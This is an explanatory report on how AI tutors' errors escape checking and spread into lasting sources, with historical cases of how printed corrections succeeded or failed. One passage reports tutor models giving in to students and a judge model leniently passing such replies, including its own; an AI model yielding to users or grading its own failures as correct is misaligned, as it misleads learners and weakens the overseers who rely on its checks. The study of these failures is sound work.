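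There is some evidence that people and models find the same questions hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports results on 160 reasoning problems. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of models failed, compared with 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of models got right.

The reverse also seems to hold, at least for questions about images. *HumanVQA* (2026) identified 518 questions that at least 85% of people got right, and tested eleven strong models on them. Of these questions, 257 were missed by at least one model, but only two were missed by nine or more. On questions that are easy for people, then, a second model would often catch the first one's mistake. The errors that nearly all models share may therefore be mostly on questions that people find hard, where students and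 teachers are least able to notice them.

### Using one model to check another

Developers often use a second model to check a tutor's answers, because people are too slow to read them all. Suppose the tutor and the checker are each wrong on 10% of questions, and the checker flags any answer that differs from its own. If they err independently and choose among three wrong options at random, the checker will miss an error on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 of questions, or about 3 in 1,000. But if the checker also gets half of the tutor's missed questions wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will miss an error on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 of questions, or 30 in 1,000.

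Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The overestimate was especially large for models from the same company. The judges also underestimated stronger models, since a judge can't mark a right answer as correct when it gets the question wrong itself. A developer who used last year's model to grade a new tutor might therefore underestimate how much the tutor had improved.

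A judge can also miss errors because it is too lenient. GPT-5.2 was one of the two judges in Kasneci and Kasneci's study, and it passed all 322 of the replies in which it had itself given in to the student. It also passed 200 of Claude's 210 failures, so the cause seems to be a low standard for what counts as correcting a student rather than favoritism toward its own replies. Claude, the other judge, missed only four of its own 210 failures.

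Showing the checker an earlier assessment can make its checking worse. In one part of the logic study, a model saw the expert's solution together with feedback from a less informed version of itself. When the earlier feedback had missed an error, the model often missed it too, much as writers repeat errors from the sources they cite.

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model it will assess, using questions with known answers. This takes human work, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. In Pardos and Bhandari's study, checking one of ChatGPT's mathematics solutions took about 38 seconds on average. At that rate, one person could check 1,000 in about ten and a half hours.

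## How AI errors return to the sources that later tutors use

Even careful checking will miss some of a tutor's errors, and people may copy those errors into sources that outlast the tutor. Suppose a student posts a tutor's wrong answer on a website, and another developer later collects that page as training text. The second developer's tutor may repeat the error even after the first developer has fixed it. The page is a downstream copy, meaning a text, lesson, dataset or model that copied an error from an earlier source.

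### A phrase that nobody meant to write

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the term to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software used to digitise them apparently ran two columns of text together. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that in a 1959 paper, "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

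Decades later, the term turned up in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The phrase therefore seems to have arisen twice by accident, so a shared oddity doesn't always prove copying.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature had retracted one of them, and MDPI had changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in another. Elsevier first defended the wording in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

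### Dating the error

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still produced it. The researchers then compared what was publicly known about each model's training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

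The date is somewhat uncertain because the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 could partly reflect their size. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many weights, and larger models memorise more rare text. Completing a snippet of the old paper also doesn't show that a model would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to a student who asked how to photograph bacteria.

It is harder to show that models put the phrase into papers. Models can't have caused the uses in 2017 and 2019, which predate GPT-3. The retracted paper came out in 2022, and a Russian chemist flagged it that November, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for scientific fraud, suspects that a model produced the phrase and that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the text. But the authors could instead have copied older papers or made the same translation mistake.

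Developers could delete every page containing the phrase from their training text. Snoswell and colleagues object that this would also remove articles explaining the mistake, including their own. This loss would be much larger for an ordinary false claim. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that 31% of the documents on vaccines and autism in Dolma, an open training collection, support a link between the two. That is about 46,000 documents, which implies that roughly 102,000 don't. A filter that removed every page mentioning both subjects would delete more than two pages that don't support the link for each one that does. An error like the 8% figure for lichens also has no unusual phrase to search for.

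It is unclear whether current models still produce the phrase. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as models that may reproduce it, and lists none from 2026. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the term may be permanently embedded, but evidence from two 2024 models isn't enough to establish that. Newer training text includes news stories about the mistake, so a current model might complete the old snippet with the phrase and still tell a student that it is nonsense. A new test should check both how a model completes the snippet and what it tells a student who asks about the phrase.

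### Routes into lasting sources

The table separates the routes that researchers have observed from those that remain suppositions.

| From | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scanned papers | training data | observed |
| Web pages and preprints | chatbots' answers | observed |
| Chatbots' answers | published papers | strong for invented references, uncertain for false facts |
| One model's output | another model's training data | known to happen, but without a traced error |
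| Tutors' answers | public web pages | supposed |
| Tutors' answers | lesson plans and student notes | supposed |

Invented references are the best evidence that models' errors reach journals. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which the same researchers flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in open-access biomedical papers. A typical fabrication combined a plausible title with an identifier belonging to an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The audit can't show which models, if any, produced the fabrications, but by one estimate 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of help from a language model. A false number attached to a real reference is harder to catch than an invented reference, which readers can detect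 by looking it up.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted an error to see whether it would spread. In early 2024, she and her colleagues published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about bixonimania, an invented eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. At least one preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real. Some of their answers mentioned it to users who had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

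A few months is a short time to retrain three models, so some of the chatbots may have found the pages by searching the web. If so, taking the pages down could have stopped the error without changing the models' weights. But by then the error might have spread to people. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper. The researchers almost certainly didn't read the preprints closely, but it isn't known whether a chatbot led them to them.

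The routes that matter most for schools have the least evidence. OpenAI's message counts show that teachers use ChatGPT heavily for lesson planning, but the counts don't measure how many errors end up in lessons. A teacher who copies an error onto a printed worksheet causes secondary spread, in which people or texts pass on an error they got from the tutor. The worksheet would enter a training dataset only if it appeared online or in another collection that developers use.

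Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Freethink warns that this could embed errors more deeply and make their origin harder to identify. But none of these cases traces a single error from a tutor's answer into a lasting source and back into a later tutor.

### Copying that makes sense for each person

Economists have long studied information cascades, in which people copy others' choices and stop using their own evidence. The group can end up agreeing on something false even though each person is reasoning correctly.

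Suppose teachers choose, one after another, between two explanations of a historical event. Each teacher's own reading points to the right explanation 70% of the time. Teachers can see what earlier teachers chose but not what they read, and a teacher whose evidence is evenly split follows their own reading. If the first two both choose the wrong explanation, the third should copy them even if their own reading points to the right one, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth teacher learns nothing from the third's choice, so they and every later teacher face the same two-to-one balance and copy too.

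The first two teachers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start from the same position. The chance that the teachers eventually settle on the wrong explanation is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many teachers there are. If 1,000 teachers had pooled their reading instead, they would almost certainly have got it right.

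The result depends on people seeing conclusions without the evidence behind them, as a student does when a tutor gives no sources. But one good piece of public evidence can end a cascade, because everyone can work out that the whole agreement rests on two people's reading.

### Lock-in through a shared AI

An error is harder to correct if people keep becoming more confident in it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) show how this could happen when an AI learns from the people it advises. In their model, an AI and a group of people estimate the same unknown quantity, and the people keep measuring it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice.

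Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Beliefs converge on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

and they have no chance of doing so if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, so confidence that passes from the people to the AI and back returns 44% larger. After ten round trips it has grown about 38-fold, which swamps the new measurements. With both weights at 0.09, it shrinks to about 12% of its original size.

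Lock-in therefore depends on double counting, and on the AI becoming more confident with each person it learns from. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the AI did the same and gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Beginners often would trust it that much, though experts might not. Some participants in the experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot assumed it knew better than they did.

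The loop is probably weak for most school subjects, because a tutor learns about topics such as the tilt of the Earth's axis mainly from published text, not from what its students believe. It could be stronger for questions where developers train models to give answers that users prefer. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from people, could move beliefs back towards the truth.

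The evidence from simulations and real conversations is suggestive at best. In the simulations, 100 agents repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their opinions, and they converged on extreme views on all four topics. But GPT-4.1-Nano played both the agents and the authority, so the convergence could reflect that model's tendencies. The agents also never received new evidence.

The researchers also analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. On moral, political and religious subjects, the range of ideas in users' messages narrowed over time with GPT-4 but widened with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at three dates when a new version replaced an old one, though the researchers can't yet explain why. A narrower range of ideas doesn't mean that more of them are false, since a class's ideas also become less diverse when it gives up five myths about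 the seasons for the correct explanation.

### How fast a shared AI should learn from its users

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop in which people influence both each other and the AI. Each person gets only one piece of evidence, at the start, and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to and the output of an AI that tracks a weighted average of everyone's beliefs.

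If people listen mostly to their own group, the larger group gets too much influence. A group twice the size of another should have twice its influence, but can have nearly four times its influence. When both groups rely on the AI equally, an AI that gives this larger group more than 80% of the weight in training always makes the final beliefs less accurate.

The main result is that if the AI updates too quickly, practically no choice of training weights improves beliefs across the whole range of communities considered. With slower updating, some choices do. A fast AI could still help a particular community, but its developer would have to know a lot about who listens to whom.

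This result depends on the assumption that no new evidence arrives. A developer who fixes an error using a reliable outside source adds new evidence, so the result isn't an argument against correcting tutors quickly.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that replacing specialised local AIs with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. For this result, they assume that each group has first-hand information about only one topic and relies most on the AI for that topic. This assumption may fit local history or a regional language, but it hardly fits chemistry.

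### Accurate advice that discourages learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a danger that can arise even when the AI makes no errors. In their model, people need both general knowledge that everyone shares and specific knowledge about their own situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how stocks and bonds work and how much risk they can bear. People usually learn both kinds through the same effort, and the general knowledge benefits everyone. If an AI gives good personal advice, people put less effort into learning, and the community's general knowledge shrinks.

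Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of the community's best estimate. From one period to the next, it changes according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + Σ²,

where E is total effort, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If X = 1, Σ² = 0.1 and all effort stops, the stock falls by half in ten periods.

Whether general knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the payoff from effort makes them cut their effort by less than 4%, a more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't make it collapse. If they cut their effort by more than 4%, a community whose general knowledge falls below a certain level will eventually lose all of it. If the AI is also accurate enough, the community will lose all of it however much it knew at the start.

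*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure this response, so their paper doesn't show which case applies. It also criticises the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend when AI already helps scientists design new proteins, an example Acemoglu and colleagues give themselves. In an extension where AI produces some general knowledge, the collapse stops above zero.

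In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model disappears before the next arrives. In real schools, teachers who learned their subject without AI work alongside younger colleagues for decades. Until they retire, these older teachers could pass on what they know and notice a tutor's errors.

People may be contributing less to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Volunteers also correct mistakes in public on these sites. A tutor good enough to replace the sites could therefore leave fewer people able to spot the errors it still makes.

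### A test on expert forecasters

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that models' errors were spreading to a large group of people, using data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which at first seems consistent with the agreement between models on multiple-choice errors.

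But this figure overstates how much the models share false beliefs. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

To test whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the true outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the true outcomes, the models' estimated influence was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For every 10 percentage points between a model's forecast and the crowd's, the crowd moved an estimated 0.23 points towards the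 model (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.73).

The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The original test also measured the crowd's new position from the first forecast after February 1, 2023, so people often had only a few months to be influenced. Any forecasters who consulted ChatGPT in that period were using an older model than the three Spiro tested.

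Metaculus forecasters are also much harder to mislead than most learners. The crowd's forecasting error was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement. Metaculus combines forecasts with a type of median, which barely moves if a few people copy a chatbot. A student new to a subject has neither advantage. Spiro recommends repeating the test with less expert groups and running experiments that give AI help to randomly chosen forecasters.

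Spiro also compared the direction of people's and models' errors across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate probabilities in much the same areas as the models did (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards, the resemblance disappeared. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the earlier match suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people.

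## Which corrections worked in print

Correcting an error means changing the text that contains it, and also reaching the people who have learned it and the texts that repeat it. Researchers have studied what happened after critics published rebuttals, journals retracted papers, physicists audited schoolbooks and Wikipedia's volunteers deleted false entries. Some of these efforts changed the original text quickly, but few did much to correct the copies.

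### Critics cited as supporters

The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people change their behavior when they know someone is watching them. It is named after a Western Electric factory where, in the 1920s and 1930s, workers supposedly produced more whether managers raised or lowered the lighting. Later researchers reanalysed the data and found little sign of it. One of them, Stephen Jones, concluded in 1992 that there was "slender or no evidence" for the effect in the best-known part of the study.

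Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, read 613 peer-reviewed articles that cited Jones or either of two other critiques and recorded whether each treated the effect as real.

| Critique | Affirmed the effect | Neutral | Rejected it | Affirmed it and cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
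| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
| Total | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

86% of the articles that affirmed the effect cited a critique of it as support, which is citation diversion on a large scale. Franke and Kaul discussed the effect only briefly, in a paper mostly about statistics, so careless readers have some excuse. Wickström and Bendix criticized it directly, but their paper had the worst result, with 34 citing articles that affirmed the effect for each one that rejected it.

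Letrud and Hernes used a broad definition of affirming the Hawthorne effect. Many authors they put in the affirming group had simply cited a critique while explaining how they avoided the effect in their own experiment, without stating that the critique supported the effect. Others told readers that the effect was disputed but then treated it as real in their methods.

A more serious limitation is that citation counts don't measure how many readers a critique persuaded. A researcher who stops believing in the Hawthorne effect usually has no reason to mention it again. Suppose 1,000 researchers read a critique and it persuades 700. If 5% of the 700 later write about the effect, they produce 35 negative citations. If half of the other 300 keep using the effect and cite the critique, they produce 150 affirming citations. The affirming citations outnumber the negative ones by more than four to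 one, although the critique persuaded most of its readers. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that the silent readers could be the majority.

They also chose only critiques that other authors had cited extensively. A completely successful critique might not qualify, because people would soon stop writing about the subject and citing it. Their suggestion that the critiques may have helped to spread belief in the Hawthorne effect is harder to accept, because an author who wanted a reference for the effect could easily have found another one.

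Still, whatever the silent readers believed, a student who looked up the effect in these articles would mostly have found it presented as fact. Most papers never get a published critique. Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, puts the share that do at around 5% in leading psychology and psychiatry journals, some of which discourage unsolicited comments or accept them only with new data.

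### Retracted papers that people keep citing

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. It carries more authority than a critique, but the paper usually stays available, and later authors often don't mention the retraction. Research cited in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) found that when biomedical articles cite a paper after its retraction, only 5.4% of the citing passages mention the retraction. *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021) reports that 2.25% of the works that cited retracted humanities work after its retraction mentioned the retraction.

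These figures don't mean that some 95% of later citations spread a falsehood, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and a plagiarised result can be correct. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports that retraction notices gave errors or unreliable results as a reason for only 27% of the retracted papers in one large collection of scientific texts.

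Gracia also drew a random sample of papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 in a public citation database, 212 (53%) had been cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. The 397 papers received 2,210 of these late citations, an average of 5.6 each, but the median was one and a single paper received 637. Most retracted papers are therefore rarely cited afterwards, while a few are still cited often. The database marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so authors could have found nearly all of the retractions by checking it.

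Corrections may fail partly because they come late. In 2019, researchers alerted journals to 172 papers on clinical trials, alleging unethical conduct and irregular data. When editors acted, their notices appeared an average of five years after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026). Citations of the papers typically peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, so the average notice came out around the peak. The researchers found "little evidence" that retractions or other notices meaningfully affected citation rates, according to The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers*.

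Some retractions do get noticed. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which set off a scare about vaccines and autism, was retracted in 2010 amid enormous publicity. Over the following years, a growing share of authors citing it acknowledged the retraction, and some had begun discussing the paper's problems before it was retracted, according to *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (2020). Citation counts alone would not show this, because authors also cited the paper more and more often after the retraction.

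### A quarter of a million emails

If authors cite retracted papers because they don't know about the retractions, telling them should reduce these citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested this in a randomised trial of 15,921 retracted papers, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They chose half of the papers at random, and software called RetractoBot emailed the authors who had cited them, delivering 246,749 emails in January and February 2024. The researchers then counted new citations of both groups for a year, starting three months after the last email.

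The emails made no significant difference to the mean citation rate, which differed by −0.007 between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). Yet of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% hadn't known about any of the retractions before the email. Only about 6% of the emails led to an answer, though, and authors who already knew may have been less likely to reply.

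The emails probably failed partly because they went to people who had already cited the paper, while many of its future citations would come from people who hadn't. Suppose a retracted paper would receive ten citations next year, only one of them from an author who has cited it before. Even if every email works, the other nine will still appear. Some articles published during the follow-up may also have been written before the emails went out, and DeVito and colleagues plan to check whether an effect emerges later.

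The trial suggests that telling people they passed on an error won't stop others from repeating it. It didn't measure whether authors corrected their published articles or warned their students. DeVito and colleagues think reference software that flags retracted papers may already be helping. Authors see the flag while they are writing, and they can also see a notice on the paper itself, such as the one above the opioid letter, if they open the page.

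### Corrections that copies leave behind

People often copy a text without its correction. The European Union publishes its laws in many languages. When one version contains a mistake, the EU issues a notice called a corrigendum but leaves the original page in the Official Journal unchanged. For example, the French text of a 2002 directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and a corrigendum changed this to two.

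Gracia searched for 2,082 such mistakes in a collection of EU law that developers use to train language models, and found 1,989 of them (95.5%) uncorrected. The collection consists of laws as first published and seems to include no corrigenda, which would explain the high rate. In a random sample of 100 of the uncorrected mistakes, 46 changed something serious, such as a figure, a cross-reference or who the law applies to. Excluding debatable cases about a law's scope leaves 20.

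Gracia then wrote questions about 59 serious mistakes and asked five language models to answer them without seeing the law. Of the answers that matched one of the two versions, 45% matched the uncorrected one. Shown both versions side by side, the models chose the right one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time.

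The last test was easy because the labels almost stated the answer. Labels might work less well in a model's training data than in its input, which Gracia didn't test. Gracia also couldn't show that the wrong answers came from the uncorrected collections. One AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study. But the count of uncorrected laws is simple enough for others to repeat, and it fits the evidence from retractions that a correction published on a separate page is easily lost when someone copies the original.

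### Schoolbooks that nobody had to fix

In many American states, a committee must approve a textbook before schools can buy it with state money, so errors can be caught before students read them. But the physicist John Hubisz and his fellow reviewers examined the 12 most popular physical science textbooks for American middle schools and judged none of them acceptable, which suggests that the committees were missing many errors. An estimated 80% of middle school students used books from this group (Galley, 2001, *Middle School Science Texts Full of Errors, Review Finds*).

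*Middle-School Texts Don't Make the Grade* (Hubisz, 2003) describes a textbook that said gravity on the Moon is a sixth as strong as on Earth because the Moon has a sixth of the Earth's mass. The Moon has about 1/81 of the Earth's mass, and its gravity is stronger than that suggests because its surface is much closer to its centre. Another book labelled a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt as a silicon crystal. The previous edition had labelled it as a vacuum triode, so somebody had revised the caption without looking at the picture.

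More than 1,000 people asked for copies of the review within a day of an Associated Press story, and readers opened the online version over 135,000 times in its first ten months. Students looked for errors in their own books, and one group in Georgia took a list to the school board. But Hubisz's account, published more than two years after the review, mentions no publisher that corrected a book in response.

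Hubisz blames the publishers' incentives. Approval in Texas, California or Florida can determine whether a book sells across the whole state, and publishers find it cheaper to print the same book for smaller markets too. Committee members typically know little physical science, so attractive pictures and a complete list of required topics impress them more than accuracy does. Publishers employed more people to remove material that might offend lobbying groups than to check facts. Hubisz thinks this made business sense, because committees were far more likely to reject a book for causing offence than for being wrong.

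Hubisz was campaigning for better books, and a publisher might describe the process differently. If the account is right, the same buying power could be used to improve accuracy. Before a sale, a publisher badly wants the committee's approval, and fixing a caption takes a few minutes. Once the books are in classrooms, the sale is over and a correction means reprinting. A committee could make accuracy profitable by withholding payment until the publisher dealt with a physicist's list of errors, or by charging the publisher for every error left. Hubisz's team reviewed books that students were already using, so it had no payment to withhold.

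Galley's news story about the review also needed a correction because it misspelled Ronstadt's name. *Education Week* fixed the web page within a week and added a note, but the misspelling remained in subscribers' printed copies.

### From 48 chromosomes to 46

One correction that took hold was to the number of human chromosomes. Theophilus Painter, a biologist at the University of Texas, tried to determine the number in the early 1920s using thin slices of testicular tissue. Chromosomes overlap and tangle, and slicing cut some into pieces. According to Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024), Painter sometimes counted 46 and sometimes 48, and published 48 as an educated guess. Textbooks around the world repeated that number for decades.

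*History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) recounts that at least 40 studies confirmed the count of 48 chromosomes over the next 33 years. These studies could hardly have been independent, because everyone counting already knew the expected answer. In 1952, Tao-Chiuh Hsu discovered that a dilute salt solution spreads chromosomes apart, making them much easier to count. The better technique didn't help much while people still expected to see 48. Hsu reported 48 in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11, according to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*.

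Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Lund, Sweden, combined Hsu's solution with a drug that stops cells mid-division, when chromosomes are most compact. They also squashed whole cells instead of slicing them. In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), they reported 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 lung cells from four embryos. They called this "a very unexpected finding" and declined to generalise it to all human cells until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm.

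Tjio and Levan also learned that three colleagues had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells the previous spring, but had put the study aside because they couldn't find all 48. Tjio and Levan then looked again at photographs that other researchers had published as evidence for 48 and found that many fitted 46 better, including one of Hsu's reproduced in a 1953 book. Anyone could have counted the chromosomes in these pictures, just as any pupil could have tested the tongue map.

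The error lasted 33 years, but Ford and Hamerton independently confirmed the correction within months. *The Chromosomes of Man* (1956) reports the same number in cells of the kind Tjio and Levan had wanted someone to check. By 1960, so many laboratories were studying human chromosomes that researchers from some of them met in Denver to agree on a single naming system, described in *A proposed standard system of nomenclature of human mitotic chromosomes*. It is less clear how soon schoolbooks adopted the corrected number, and some probably took a revision cycle or two.

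Several things made the correction of the human chromosome count from 48 to 46 easier to accept than a critique of the Hawthorne effect. The evidence was a clear photograph in which a sceptical reader could count to 46. Other laboratories could repeat the method and get the same answer. Painter was reportedly mortified, but nobody's products or treatments depended on 48. The correction also gave people a new number to use, whereas a researcher who gives up the Hawthorne effect has to find another explanation for how participants behave.

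The new count of 46 also quickly became useful. In 1958, researchers in Paris found an extra chromosome in children with Down syndrome, for a total of 47. A doctor who still believed the normal number was 48 would have concluded that these children had one too few. After that, anyone who worked with human chromosomes needed the right number to make sense of their results, so they could learn it without reading the 1956 paper.

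### Why Wikipedia removes some errors in minutes

On Wikipedia, anyone can correct an error in the text that everyone else reads. Several people have tested how well this works by planting false statements. In an early test, Alexander Halavais added subtle errors, such as a false claim that a Disney film had won an Oscar. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

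The philosopher P.D. Magnus suspected that when one person planted several errors, Wikipedia looked better at catching them than it was, because volunteers who catch one bad edit often check that person's other changes. Magnus tried to avoid this problem when inserting false claims into articles about philosophers in late 2007. *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists 36 claims in its raw data. Within 48 hours, volunteers had removed 15 and flagged three as needing a source, leaving 18 unfixed. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008) gives a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, so volunteers who noticed a claim usually did so the same day.

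Despite Magnus's precautions, two volunteers made six of the 15 removals, each undoing three claims in a row. They may have recognised one bad edit and used it to find the others. Dull claims had a good chance of surviving, though lurid ones were not always the first to be removed. A volunteer took two minutes to delete the claim that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard, but the claim that Kant's friends passed around his much admired poetry stayed up. Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got "surprisingly similar" results.

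Volunteers are much better at catching whole articles about things that don't exist. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles that volunteers eventually deleted. Trusted editors check new articles soon after they appear, and they or others flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. Only 1% lasted more than a year. The true share of long-lived hoaxes must be higher, because the count leaves out hoaxes nobody has found yet.

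A hoax that survives its first day has an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, compared with 1% for a new one. Editors remove the clumsy hoaxes first, so the survivors tend to look like real articles. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, people shown a hoax next to a genuine article picked out the hoax only 66% of the time. A computer program was right 86% of the time, partly because it used information that wasn't on the page, such as the creator's past edits and how often other articles had previously mentioned the subject.

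Errors that survive on Wikipedia can spread beyond it. At least one nonfiction book presented Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, as real before editors exposed the hoax in 2015. In 2008 a 17-year-old student added, as a private joke, that coatis are also called "Brazilian aardvarks". According to Wikipedia's article on its own reliability, the name lasted six years and reached hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses. Wikipedia's editors later cited one of the newspapers as a source for the name, much as Ahmadjian had unknowingly cited himself on lichens. Deleting the joke from Wikipedia in 2014 did not correct the books.

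Wikipedia is also slow to correct an article that becomes wrong without anyone editing it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Of these, 71.6% needed fixing, usually because an editor had added the citation before the journal retracted the paper. The citations that needed fixing stayed up for a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a visible warning.

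The difference between minutes and years probably comes from how volunteers find errors. They watch the list of recent changes, where a false edit shows up, but a retraction on a journal's website changes nothing on Wikipedia, so no one has a reason to look. A program called RetractionBot was made to fill this gap by flagging citations of retracted papers. Editors fixed flagged citations faster, but this doesn't prove that the flags caused the repairs, since the program didn't choose citations at random. Editors took longer to fix citations of papers that other researchers had cited heavily, perhaps because they hesitate to challenge a famous source.

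### What the successful corrections had in common

| Correction | Who is told | Does the source text change? | Do downstream copies change? | Time taken | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published critique | readers of the critique | no | rarely | still failing after decades | moderate; persuaded readers are invisible |
| Retraction | people who check the journal or a database | it gains a notice | rarely | about five years to a notice in one group of trials | strong that few authors mention it; weaker on citation rates |
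| Emails to citing authors | people who already cited the paper | no | not measured; no fall in new citations | one year of follow-up | strong; large randomised trial |
| Public review of schoolbooks | press, teachers, school boards | no change reported | no change reported | unknown | weak |
| New chromosome count | specialists, then doctors | new work replaced the old number | yes, in research and medicine | 33 years to find; months to confirm | good for research, weak for schoolbooks |
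| Removing false Wikipedia edits | no one needs to be | yes | no | hours, if noticed | good; planted errors |
| Fixing retracted citations on Wikipedia | editors, through a program | yes | no | median 3.7 years | good on delay, weaker on causes |

The corrections that worked best changed the material people would read or use next, so readers didn't have to find a separate notice. Someone who opens a repaired Wikipedia article gets the right version even if they never knew of the mistake. After 1956, researchers saw the corrected count of 46 in nearly everything they read about human chromosomes. A critique, retraction or corrigendum helps only those who find it as well as the original, and most readers of the original don't find it.

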